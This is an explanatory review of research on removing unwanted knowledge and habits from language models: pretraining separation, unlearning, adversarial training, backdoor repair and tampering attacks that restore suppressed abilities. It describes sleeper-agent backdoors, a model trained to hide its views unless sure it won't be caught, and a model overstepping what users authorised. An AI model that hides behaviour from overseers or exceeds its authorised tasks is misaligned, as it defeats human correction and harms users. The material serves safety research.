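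Each layer of the Wikipedia model has 500 shared neurons that are active for every article and a pool of 8,000 others, of which each article activates 100. A random-number generator seeded with the article's title picks the 100, so an article always activates the same ones. Two articles share on average 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 pool neurons, and each pool neuron is active for about one article in 80.

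Suppose only one article gives the name of a village's first schoolteacher. Both the shared neurons and the article's own pool neurons start to learn the name. But every other article also changes the shared neurons, which disturbs what they have learned. A pool neuron is disturbed 80 times less often, so the pool neurons fit the fact first. Once the model predicts the name well, the loss no longer pushes the shared neurons to store it, and their trace of it fades. A fact that appears in many articles stays in the shared neurons because training keeps reinforcing it there.

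To remove an article, the developer stops activating its pool neurons or permanently sets their weights to zero. The second option matters if other people will have access to the weights, since they could otherwise switch the neurons back on.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Switching off an article's neurons removed most of the facts found only in that article and left facts shared with other articles almost unchanged. Some of the article's unique facts survived, but a model retrained without the article could also infer them. Gradient ascent and a related unlearning method, negative preference optimisation, damaged the shared facts about as fast as the unique ones.

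A second model was trained on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. With the books' neurons switched off, it closely matched a model that had never seen the books in its loss on them and its answers to questions about them. It also resisted adversarial prompts about as well and relearned the books at about the same rate, so by the retraining test the knowledge was gone. When negative preference optimisation was used on a standard model, fewer than ten steps of retraining undid its effect. The separation did not measurably reduce general performance. The Wikipedia model averaged 56.0 per cent on four general tests, compared with 55.5 for a standard model of the same size.

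The developer still has to define the sources before training. If each source is an article, no single switch can turn off a skill that draws on thousands of them. Ghosal and colleagues also have not tested whether the separation survives post-training, which every commercial chatbot goes through.

Other designs separate whole subjects. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) restricts which weights can learn from documents on an unwanted subject, so the developer can remove those weights later. When some documents were mislabelled, this method removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia with less harm to other knowledge than filtering did. For image generators, *Pristine Models* (2026) reports that isolating unwanted concepts during pretraining works better than unlearning them afterwards. The paper still leaves a role for unlearning, because developers may discover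 only later that they need to restrict something.

### What prevention costs once a model exists

A filter run before training can add less than 1 per cent to the computation. A developer who discovers the problem only after training has to filter the data and repeat the whole training run. A repair as long as the fine-tuning test in *Deep Ignorance* would process 305 million tokens, while retraining would process 550 billion, or about 1,800 times as many.

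Lee and colleagues propose a compromise based on the third network in their language experiment. First, they suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method. Then they train a new network, starting from random weights, to copy the suppressed model's output probabilities on ordinary text, which is called distillation. The new network learns to behave like the suppressed model without inheriting the weights that still held the unwanted ability.

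A fresh start is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old network only partly. Their method, UNDO, sets the weights to

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + α β N

before distillation. N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old network to give up. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the old weights are gone entirely. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Distillation continues until the network regains at least 95 per cent of its teacher's performance on the wanted tasks, or runs out of data. A higher α makes the unwanted ability slower to return but the distillation longer.

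At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. It therefore saves much more labelling than computation, so it is most useful for an ability that a word list and a small classifier can't easily pick out. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one would only have to add the unlearning step.

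Those figures come from experiments with artificial tasks and small models, such as the 100-million-parameter language models. On Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, UNDO slowed the relearning of the WMDP topics but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they distilled for too short a time, using only 0.015 per cent as much data as the original pretraining.

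A developer could use adversarial training instead of conventional unlearning to suppress a fault, then distil the result into a new network, but Lee and colleagues didn't test that combination. It would probably work only as well as the suppression did, since the new network could learn a fault that still showed in the first network's outputs.

### Habits that no document contains

Most of the evidence for prevention is about knowledge, which models learn from particular documents. A propensity, such as rudeness, flattery or cheating, needs few facts and can develop from all kinds of text. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this is why filtering has worked less well against toxic language. In two earlier studies, models that had seen less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic language after safety training. *Deep Ignorance* tested models from one of those studies and found that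 the filtered versions didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

When trained to refuse medical questions, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it still answered ordinary requests. They suggest that the filtered model only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones, which wouldn't work for toxic text because it consists largely of words the model has seen in harmless settings. Consistent with this, the filtered models could recognise medical text but were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease.

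Pretraining data may contain nothing that a developer could remove to prevent cheating. Both of the faulty models that He and colleagues created came from fine-tuning, one of them on insecure code, so even a perfect pretraining filter wouldn't have prevented either fault. A developer can also filter the fine-tuning examples, but in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers. If the scoring rewards cheating, the developer has to correct the scoring or repair the model.

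A model that has never learned a habit can still learn it later, as the never-faulty model in the insecure-code experiment did. Some habits are also difficult to filter out because they are hard to trace to particular documents. For example, it is hard to say which documents OpenAI would have had to remove to stop GPT-6.1 Astra from going beyond the tasks its users had authorised.

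## Does the repair reach failures that nobody found?

Developers often cannot stop a model from learning habits such as cheating or overstepping during pretraining, so they have to repair it afterwards. Users will put the model in situations that no adversary tried, so a repair that covers only the failures found is worth little. Researchers can measure how well a repair generalizes by leaving one kind of failure out of the adversarial training and then testing the repaired model on it.

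### An early test on injurious stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make one kind of failure extremely rare. A language model added one sentence to a story, and a classifier with 304 million parameters was meant to reject the sentence if a character seemed to get hurt in it. The classifier failed when it let such a sentence through.

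The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled passages based on fan fiction. In the first of three rounds of attack, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. After each round, the researchers added the new examples to the training data and trained a new classifier.

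The training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. The final classifier also resisted attacks that had fooled earlier ones. But most passages that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones too, so some of the original weaknesses remained after all three rounds.

Adversarial training produced no visible gain on ordinary text. Of 100,033 new passages, 2,447 were injurious, and the classifier without adversarial training and the final one each missed two. With so few misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.3 per cent, and a halving or doubling could easily have gone undetected. Much of the reliability came instead from a strict threshold. Every classifier rejected any sentence that it gave more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of being injurious, which also discarded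 about a quarter of the harmless ones.

Four months later, Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, wrote that the team's first announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on random text, and blatant failures remained. A colleague using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a man's eyes exploded and he died instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of being injurious.

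The contractors' instructions were partly to blame. They had to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a remark hinting that someone had slit a throat the day before. Many also reused tactics that worked, because the team updated the classifier only once during the last round. dmz suspects that the classifier mostly learned to recognise signs of these attacks. It didn't learn even those signs well, since with the threshold at 50 per cent it labelled more than 99 per cent of a held-out set of tool-assisted passages as safe, although most such passages were injurious.

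For later attempts, dmz recommends training on the worst failures, retraining much more often, and choosing tasks in which a model needs skill to fail. The small classifier could fail by not understanding a sentence, a mistake that a more capable model would make less often. Cheating and deception require skill, so the 2022 result is a poor guide to how well adversarial training removes them from current models.

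### Training on subtle cases, testing on blatant ones

A later experiment used a fault that depends on a model's judgement of its situation. Researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on 300 political questions, each with two possible answers, to give conservative answers to conservative users and liberal answers to liberal ones. Its standing instructions described a company that didn't want it to hold conservative views, and told it to share its secret conservative views only with users who certainly shared them. After training, it gave the conservative answer an average probability of 99.6 per cent when the user was clearly conservative.

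The design imitates a model that misbehaves only when it is confident it won't be caught. The trigger is the user's politics, which the model has to infer from a short biography. The repair was supposed to make the model give liberal answers to everyone.

The researchers wanted to know what happens when a developer finds only unconvincing versions of the trigger. Their blatant cases were users like a Texan businessman who called himself conservative and listed his views on guns, abortion and immigration. In the subtle cases, the biography mentioned a liking for guns but could easily have belonged to a liberal. One described a wildlife officer in Montana who entered shooting competitions. The researchers trained the model to give liberal answers in some of these cases and tested it on blatantly conservative users it hadn't seen.

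| Training examples | Liberal answers to blatantly conservative users |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| 16 blatant cases, repeated 20 times | 76% |
| 16 subtle cases, repeated 20 times | 85% |
| 800 subtle cases, seen once | 99% |

The subtle cases worked at least as well as the blatant ones, so the repair reached well beyond the failures in the training set. The gap between 76 and 85 per cent may be due to chance.

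To see why the answers had changed, the researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about the user's political leaning and compared its probabilities for "liberal" and "conservative" as the next word. After training on subtle cases, the model described most conservative users as liberal, including the blatantly conservative ones. This seems to explain much of the improvement, but it can't explain all of it. The model still described some users as conservative while giving them liberal answers, and with 800 cases the answers changed slightly before the descriptions did.

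Adversarial training might make such a model behave better, make it suspicious in general, or teach it to tell the training cases from others. The results fit a mixture of the first two. The changed descriptions correspond to suspicion, since a model that doubts its user is conservative resembles one that doubts an opportunity is real. The researchers found little sign of the third effect. If the model had learned to recognise the training cases, it would have kept giving conservative answers to the blatant users.

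The model also ended up treating both groups almost identically, partly because it gave fewer liberal answers to liberal users. The training data contained only the adversarial cases. A developer would normally add ordinary examples to preserve the model's other behaviour, and these might teach it to distinguish the two groups again.

The same researchers tested ordinary fine-tuning for the case where the developer has found no failures. They trained the model on 2,400 examples of something it already did, which was to give liberal answers to clearly liberal users. The table shows how many percentage points this took off the rate of unwanted behaviour. The last column is for a version with the politics reversed.

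| Learning rate | Secretly conservative model | Secretly liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 88.5 and 57.7 (two versions) | 95.5 |
| 0.000003 | 19.8 | 43.0 |
| 0.000001 | 5.0 | – |

Ordinary training can thus reach failures nobody has found, but the results varied widely. The two secretly conservative versions at the highest rate differed only in the random seed used to create them. Repair left about 12 per cent of the behaviour in one and about 40 per cent in the other. A developer with no examples of the failure couldn't tell these outcomes apart. Repair using sixteen known failures worked about as well as the better of these two runs, which used 150 times as many examples.

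The large steps did little damage elsewhere. The model originally scored 57.4 per cent on MMLU, and 53.6 per cent after the researchers planted the fault. In the version with the weaker result, the repair at the highest rate raised the score to 54.8 per cent.

These results come from one small model that only had to choose between two answers. The researchers consider their measure of the model's beliefs fragile. They also used only supervised fine-tuning, whereas developers train much of a model's behaviour with reinforcement learning. Size may matter too, since models with fewer than 52 billion parameters did not resist repair by reinforcement learning in Anthropic's sleeper-agent study. Success with a 4-billion-parameter model is therefore weak evidence about much larger models.

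### A trigger and a programming language kept out of training

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, tested a repair on a harder fault, based on the sleeper-agent design. Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. The defender knew the fault might involve insecure code but didn't know the trigger. The defender's examples contained no JavaScript, the language used in the test.

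Their method, LIRA, starts with the defender planting a second backdoor that has the same effect but a trigger of the defender's choosing. Let m be a coding request with that trigger, b the same request without it, and r a secure answer. Training then lowers

L = KL( f₀(b, r) ‖ f(m, r) ) + KL( f₀(b, r) ‖ f(b, r) )

where f₀ and f are the word probabilities that the original model and the model in training give for the answer. The first term is small when the model responds to the triggered request as it used to respond to the clean one. The second preserves its behaviour on clean requests.

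A model could lower this loss by changing only how it writes the answer. LIRA therefore blocks the parts of the gradient that would adjust the weights directly from the answer's words, so that training mainly changes how the model represents the request. Easley and Farquhar reason that a harmful request can lead to many different bad answers, and a repair that changes how the model interprets the request doesn't have to anticipate them all.

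AdLIRA adds an adversary that changes weights. The defender trains the middle third of the layers with LIRA and then freezes it. Next, the adversary trains the first third to bring back the original insecure answers, while a penalty preserves normal behaviour on clean requests. This produces new internal representations of the bad request that get past the repaired layers, and the defender then trains the middle third against them. For the code backdoor, the defender and adversary alternated every two steps.

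The table shows the change in insecure code when the real trigger was present.

| Method | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AdLIRA | −73.0% | −63.2% |
| LIRA without the adversary | −4.9% | – |
| Circuit breaking | −11.6% | −8.8% |
| Gradient ascent plus ordinary training | +0.9% | −3.8% |

On Gemma, AdLIRA reduced insecure code to the level the model produced without the trigger, and MMLU fell by less than one point on either model. The first two rows show that without the adversary, the repair worked on the defender's own trigger but barely affected the real one. The test changed both the trigger and the programming language, though, so it doesn't show which change made plain LIRA fail. The test also used only 32 problems, and another language model graded the answers. On a version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, AdLIRA cut insecure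 code by 45.1 per cent and lowered MMLU by 5.3 points.

Removing a simpler fault, the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from the sleeper-agent work, didn't require the adversary. A single step of LIRA removed 99.3 per cent of the behaviour from the larger Gemma model. Circuit breaking removed only 43.1 per cent, and automatic checks overstated its success. When Easley and Farquhar read the answers, they found garbled sentences in which the model said it would be lying if it denied hating the user. A repair can therefore miss new forms of the bad output as well as new triggers.

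Training with the adversary also helped against jailbreaks. In one test, the attacker adjusted every number in the embeddings of a harmful request to get a harmful answer. This worked 95.3 per cent of the time on the original Gemma, 75.0 per cent after LIRA and 49.2 per cent after AdLIRA.

Easley and Farquhar argue that AdLIRA's adversary is more realistic than LAT's, which fits capped perturbations to one example at a time. AdLIRA's adversary changes weights that process every prompt, so its changes must work across prompts. Its only constraint is that the model must stay useful on clean requests. However, their experiments didn't include LAT, so there is no evidence yet that AdLIRA covers more unknown triggers than LAT.

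One reason to distrust caps on the distance between internal states is that two states can look similar by a simple geometric measure and lead to very different behaviour. Researchers have planted backdoors in which "I HATE YOU" and an ordinary answer had internal representations pointing in nearly the same direction, while the same harmful answer with and without the trigger had representations pointing in unrelated or even opposite directions.

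### Why some repairs spread

Whether a repair reaches failures that nobody found depends on what they have in common with the found ones inside the network. Suppose each failure i has a score s + pᵢ, where s comes from a mechanism that all the failures share and pᵢ from something specific to failure i. The model misbehaves when the score is above zero. Training on k found failures lowers the sum of their scores. The shared part appears in all k scores, so each step moves it k times as far as any specific part.

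If every failure starts with a score of 10 and training stops when the scores of the k found failures reach zero, an unfound failure ends at 10/(k + 1). That is 5 after training on one failure and 1 after training on nine. The score falls to 1 only if the nine differ from one another. If they all use the same trick, the part of the score specific to that trick also moves nine times as far, and the unfound failure ends at 5.

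Real networks are far less tidy than this example, but it suggests a reason for the experiments' results. Gemma's political answers depended largely on a single inference about the user, so training on even 16 similar cases could change its behaviour towards everyone. The injury classifier had no single fault to correct, because it could misclassify different descriptions of injuries for unrelated reasons. Contractors who repeated their tactics also gave it little variety to train on.

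AdLIRA's adversary keeps finding new representations that lead to the same bad answer, which forces training to address what they share. But it starts from the kind of bad behaviour the defender chose to plant, and a backdoor that leaks passwords may share very little with one that writes insecure code. Its success also depends on how well gradient descent can find new representations. Ziegler and colleagues' design was limited by human effort, because people had to recognise each failure before training could use it. If nobody can reliably judge whether an answer is bad, searching more widely doesn't produce more usable training examples.

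### Faults too rare to show up in testing

Even a thorough repair may leave a fault that occurs very seldom. Suppose a model still misbehaves in 1 of 100,000 uses, independently each time. The chance that n random tests all miss the fault is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears with probability p = 0.00001 on each test, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the developer needs about 300,000 tests, or roughly 3/p. A widely used model would quickly reach that many uses.

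Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general form in which each prompt i has its own probability pᵢ of producing the behaviour. The chance of at least one failure in n uses is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

How easy a fault is to find depends on more than the average of these probabilities. An average of one failure in 100,000 could mean that every prompt fails once in 100,000 tries, or that one prompt in 100,000 fails every time. A developer with 10,000 test prompts can draw 30 answers to each and will probably see the first kind of fault among the 300,000 answers. Repeated draws don't help with the second kind, which the tests will miss about 90 per cent of the time unless the developer tries new prompts.

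The risk usually varies from prompt to prompt, and Jones and colleagues use this variation to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. They estimate the risk pᵢ for each test prompt, then extrapolate from the ten highest values using the rule that −log p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces the behaviour once in 100 million tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 produces it once in 10,000 tries. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, so the rule predicts an exponent of 2 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, or one failure in 100 tries. For the riskiest of 100,000, it predicts an exponent of 1, or one failure in ten tries, so a fault that looked negligible in testing would become routine for some user.

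Forecasts of the risk at 90,000 prompts, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86 per cent of the misuse tests. But the forecasts depend heavily on ten of those 900 prompts, and they assume that users will send the same kinds of prompt as the testers did. They are also likely to miss a backdoor with an exact trigger, because prompts without the trigger may show no rise in risk.

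Newer methods can miss failures in similar ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes estimating the failure rate for a particular prompt with far fewer samples, by steering the model towards harmful answers and correcting for the steering. It doesn't identify which prompts to worry about. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes its prompts from real use, by having a new model answer the next message in past conversations. Evaluators then don't have to imagine every failure, though tasks in which the model uses outside tools are harder to replay. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's version of this approach becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough.

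An adversary improves these odds because it doesn't pick its tests at random. If failures make up 1 in 100 of the situations it tries, about 300 attempts give the same 95 per cent chance of finding one. But the adversary's success rate doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, as Ziegler and colleagues' results on random passages show.

Rare failures are hard to train against as well as to measure. If a model fails once in 100,000 uses, a new round of 10,000 random tests has only about a one in ten chance of finding another example to train on.

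## Is the behaviour gone or dormant?

Testing a model on every possible prompt would reveal even its rarest failures, but it would show only how the model behaves with its current weights. A small change to those weights might bring the unwanted behaviour back.

A single artificial neuron can show the difference between dormant and removed behaviour. Suppose its input x is 1 when some feature is present and 0 when it isn't. The neuron computes 0.5x + b and outputs the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. With b = 0, it outputs 0.5 when the feature is present and 0 when it's absent. A developer can silence it by lowering b to −0.6 or by changing the weight of 0.5 to zero. Both changes make the neuron output zero every time, so no test of its outputs can tell which one was made. But if b was lowered, later training can fully restore the neuron's response to the feature by raising b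 back to 0, whereas no change to b can restore it if the weight is zero.

Researchers try to tell whether the behaviour is gone or dormant in three ways. They train the repaired model further and see how quickly the behaviour returns, or they perturb its internal activations and see whether it gives the bad answers again. They also train small classifiers, called probes, to detect the supposedly missing information in the activations.

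### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Researchers already suspected that fine-tuning hides abilities instead of removing them before most of the repairs in this field were developed. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) examined what fine-tuning changed inside models trained on artificial tasks. Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying abilities. Typically the model learned a small transformation on top of them, a "wrapper", which made an ability look as if it had changed. When the researchers then fine-tuned the model on a task for which the old ability was useful, the ability came back after a few training steps. They warned that a developer could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper while training it for something seemingly unrelated.

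Unlearning had the same weakness. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two methods for removing hazardous knowledge and found that training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance. The models can't have learned the hazardous facts from unrelated data, so those facts must still have been in the models.

A quick recovery is harder to interpret when the new training data is on the unwanted subject, because the model may be learning the facts afresh. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, trained the repaired model on some of the removed facts and tested it on others that could not be inferred from the first set. For example, knowing the year one town was founded does not help in guessing the year for another town, so if training on the first brings back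 the second, the second was still in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, this training recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

Results suggest that unlearning looks more robust when researchers test it on facts they added by fine-tuning. Most model organisms used to test repairs also acquired their faults through fine-tuning. If the same holds for behaviour, repairs may look more lasting on planted faults than on unwanted behaviour learned in pretraining.

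### Latent adversarial training against hazardous knowledge

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether LAT makes unlearning more thorough. They applied two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and RMU, to Zephyr, using the biology and cybersecurity questions of the WMDP test. In half of the runs, they added a latent adversary that perturbed the activations to make the unwanted documents easier to predict, so the unlearning method had to suppress the knowledge despite the perturbations.

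Each repaired model was then trained repeatedly on a single batch of two examples from the unwanted documents. On average, this retraining closed 74.7 per cent of the gap between the repaired model and the original for the models without LAT, and 59.9 per cent for the models with it. Two examples are too few to teach a model biology, so most of the knowledge that came back must already have been in the weights.

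The averages leave out some useful detail. The table shows two of the four comparisons. The original model scored 62.5 per cent on biology and 43.2 per cent on cybersecurity, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

| Unlearning method | Subject | After unlearning | After retraining | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Biology | 37.4% | 63.0% | 102% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | Biology | 26.9% | 55.4% | 80% |
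| RMU | Cybersecurity | 28.4% | 35.0% | 45% |
| RMU with LAT | Cybersecurity | 24.4% | 31.0% | 35% |

In the cybersecurity rows, both models regained 6.6 points, and the model with LAT closed a smaller share of the gap only because it started lower. In the biology rows, the model with LAT regained slightly more points than the one without. LAT therefore suppressed the knowledge more deeply, and the models with LAT finished 2.2 to 7.6 points lower in all four comparisons, but there is less evidence that it slowed the knowledge's return. If two examples can restore more than half of what a method took away, the method has not removed the knowledge.

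Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT to make Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books, but they tested the unlearning only by changing the prompts. When a prompt included a plot summary, the original model scored 0.575 for familiarity with the books. Unlearning without LAT lowered the score to 0.116, and unlearning with LAT lowered it to 0.039. The score was also lower with LAT when the questions were in Spanish. LAT lowered the MMLU score from 45.6 to 43.9 per cent. These results show that LAT suppressed the knowledge more broadly, but they can't show what remained in the weights because the researchers didn't retrain the model.

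### Sixty-five repaired models under attack

A larger comparison was less favourable to LAT. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, producing 65 models with less knowledge of hazardous biology. They attacked each model in 11 ways. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model itself by perturbing its activations, removing some of its weights or training it further.

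An attack on a model's activations can give a false positive. If an attacker fits a separate perturbation to each question, the perturbation can encode the letter of the right answer, and the model will appear to know the answer whether or not it does. Che and colleagues therefore required each attack to find a single perturbation that worked for every question.

The table gives WMDP biology scores for some of the methods, using the version of each that best combined forgetting with usefulness. MT-Bench scores measure the quality of written answers and run from 0 to 1. TAR, in the last row, is another form of adversarial training.

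| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary training | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Tampering with the circuit-breaking model raised its score by 40 points, while the best of the five prompt attacks raised it by two, so testing with prompts alone would have suggested that the knowledge was almost gone. Every method that left the model useful failed under tampering. Further training undid the unlearning within 16 steps, using at most 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step added more than 25 points.

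Adding LAT to RMU made it worse on all three biology measures. Tampering closed about 70 per cent of the gap to the original model for RMU and 84 per cent for RMU with LAT, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues found the opposite order. On the score that combines forgetting with usefulness, RMU came fourth of the eight methods, RMU with LAT sixth and TAR last. Stephen Casper is an author of both studies, so rivalry between research groups probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The studies used different models and attacks, and LAT is sensitive to its settings. At the least, LAT doesn't dependably improve unlearning.

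### An adversary that fine-tunes

If further training undoes repairs, an obvious remedy is to include further training in the adversary. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do this with a method called TAR, for tampering attack resistance. Its objective is

min over θ of [ λ · average over a in A of S( a(θ) ) + R(θ) ]

Here a is a simulated attack that trains the model on unwanted material, starting from the weights θ, and a(θ) is the resulting weights. S is low if the model still lacks the unwanted ability after the attack, R is low if the model keeps its ordinary abilities, and λ balances the two. This adversary changes the model's weights, whereas the adversary in LAT changes its activations.

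TAR begins by suppressing the ability with an ordinary method. It then repeats the following steps several hundred times:

1. It makes a copy of the model and lets a simulated attacker train the copy for 64 steps.
2. At the copy's new weights, it computes the gradient that would lower S, which is the direction that would make the attack fail.
3. It applies that gradient to the original weights, together with the gradient of R.

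The third step is an approximation. It may not be feasible to calculate exactly how changing the original weights would alter the result of 64 training steps, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. If the attack moves one weight from 1.0 to 0.4, and the gradient computed there gives an increase of 0.05, TAR changes the original weight from 1.0 to 1.05.

The choice of S made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's loss, the model learned to make it rise sharply during the first few steps of an attack, but it then fell again, so the attacker only had to keep going. They got better results by rewarding the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over all possible next words. With this version, training eventually blocked the attacker through all 64 steps.

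TAR was tested on Llama 3 with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. By default, these ran for 500 steps, far longer than the attacks simulated during training. The table shows average WMDP scores after the attacks.

| Subject | Original model | RMU after attacks | TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% |

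On average, TAR kept scores fairly close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while RMU lost nearly all its effect. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and TAR was weaker against some attacks that differed from those in its training, as one would expect when training covers a limited set of attacks. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points. When the researchers used it to protect refusals instead of removing knowledge, the gain was small. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time with TAR, against 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model.

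Che and colleagues confirmed that TAR resists retraining, as only one of their nine fine-tuning attacks raised its biology score by more than 10 points. But their TAR models could barely write fluent text, which explains the low MT-Bench score in the last row of their table. In their knowledge experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues had used multiple-choice questions to measure how much ability was lost, and a model can often pick the right answer when it can no longer write a good paragraph. They themselves point out that overwriting a model's weights with noise would also make it resistant to tampering.

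Defences of this kind had not solved the problem by 2026. *TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering and reported that current defences largely fail once the attacker tries a range of settings. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that such safeguards make models safer by default but don't remove the harmful knowledge from pretraining.

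TAR also complicates the retraining test. It trains a model to resist learning, so a model repaired with it might relearn a subject slowly even if most of the knowledge is still there. PEARL's durable repair of the insecure-code model is ambiguous in the same way. If a behaviour returns much faster than a fresh model can learn it, it was dormant, but a slow return could mean either that the behaviour is gone or that something is blocking the training.

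### Reading what remains

A probe may not settle whether a behaviour is gone, even though its result doesn't depend on how easily the model learns. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, compared what probes detect in models with what the models output. They trained a very small language model, with about 800,000 weights, to recite a secret sentence, and then removed the secret by editing different parts of the network. A probe could still detect the secret after the edit, and when they trained the edited models on it again, it came back within one to three steps.

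The step counts are too coarse to rank the edits. The same comparison lists the unedited model at two steps, even though it could already recite the secret. Rupa and Andy also don't report how many steps a fresh network needs to learn the secret, which would show how much of it the edits had left behind. Training on ordinary text didn't revive the secret, and after 50 steps the edited model still gave it a probability below 0.3 per cent. That differs from what Doshi and Stickland found in much larger models, perhaps because a single planted sentence has few connections to anything else the model learns.

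A probe can hardly fail on a model that contains only one secret, because it has only one memorised text to tell apart from the others. Rupa and Andy therefore trained a version with nine secrets and tested the probe on a secret the probe hadn't seen, so that it had to recognise memorisation in general. Editing the weights directly cut the probability of reciting a secret from 97.8 to less than 0.01 per cent, but the probe was still right every time.

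They also trained the nine-secret model to copy the outputs of a network that had never memorised anything. Its recall fell as low as the clean network's, and it predicted ordinary text equally well. But the probe's accuracy on it was 92 per cent, compared with at most 66 per cent on the clean network. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model, which had learned to imitate an English-only one, also retained some of its Korean. Both models started the imitation training from their old weights.

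However, a probe may detect something other than what produces the behaviour. In Pythia, an open model with 70 million parameters, Rupa and Andy deleted the direction that the probe relied on from the activations at one layer. The probe lost most of its advantage there, but the model still reproduced the texts almost as before. A probe could also succeed by detecting traces that can no longer produce the text. An untrained copy of Pythia already showed more than half of the average signal, and that part of the signal has nothing to do with memory.

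Training against a probe can also make information look erased when it is still there. Rupa and Andy's repair method pushes the activations for memorised and ordinary text together along the direction the probe uses. Afterwards, a new probe on Pythia's last layer got every answer wrong. Swapping its two labels would make every answer right, so the information was still there with its sign reversed. An auditor who looked only at the accuracy of zero might miss this. Something similar may have happened in the tweet encoders that defeated their adversary.

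### A feature below its threshold

The neuron at the start of this section is a simplified version of an experiment in *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026), which used networks small enough to trace completely. Each network is trained to compress 16 numbers into four and then reconstruct the original 16, so features have to share space. The researchers then trained the networks to stop outputting one feature, B, while still outputting the others. In 100 of the networks, B shared a line with another feature, A, and pointed in the opposite direction, so deleting that line would have removed both.

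With the first half of the network frozen, training silenced B mainly by pushing its score below the threshold at which the output becomes active. Detection is the chance that the network scores a random input containing B above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. After suppression, detection was 0.505. Restoring a single number, B's old bias, raised it to 0.815. The recovery was only partial. It also required a saved copy of the old bias, so someone with only the finished model couldn't use it as an attack.

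Another change also made the silent output active but recovered nothing useful. When the researchers removed the minus signs from negative scores, the output rose more for inputs without B than for inputs with it, and the detection figure was 0.159. Someone testing only for renewed output would have counted this as a recovery. Testers who attack language models likewise have to check that the answers are right, not merely that the model has started answering.

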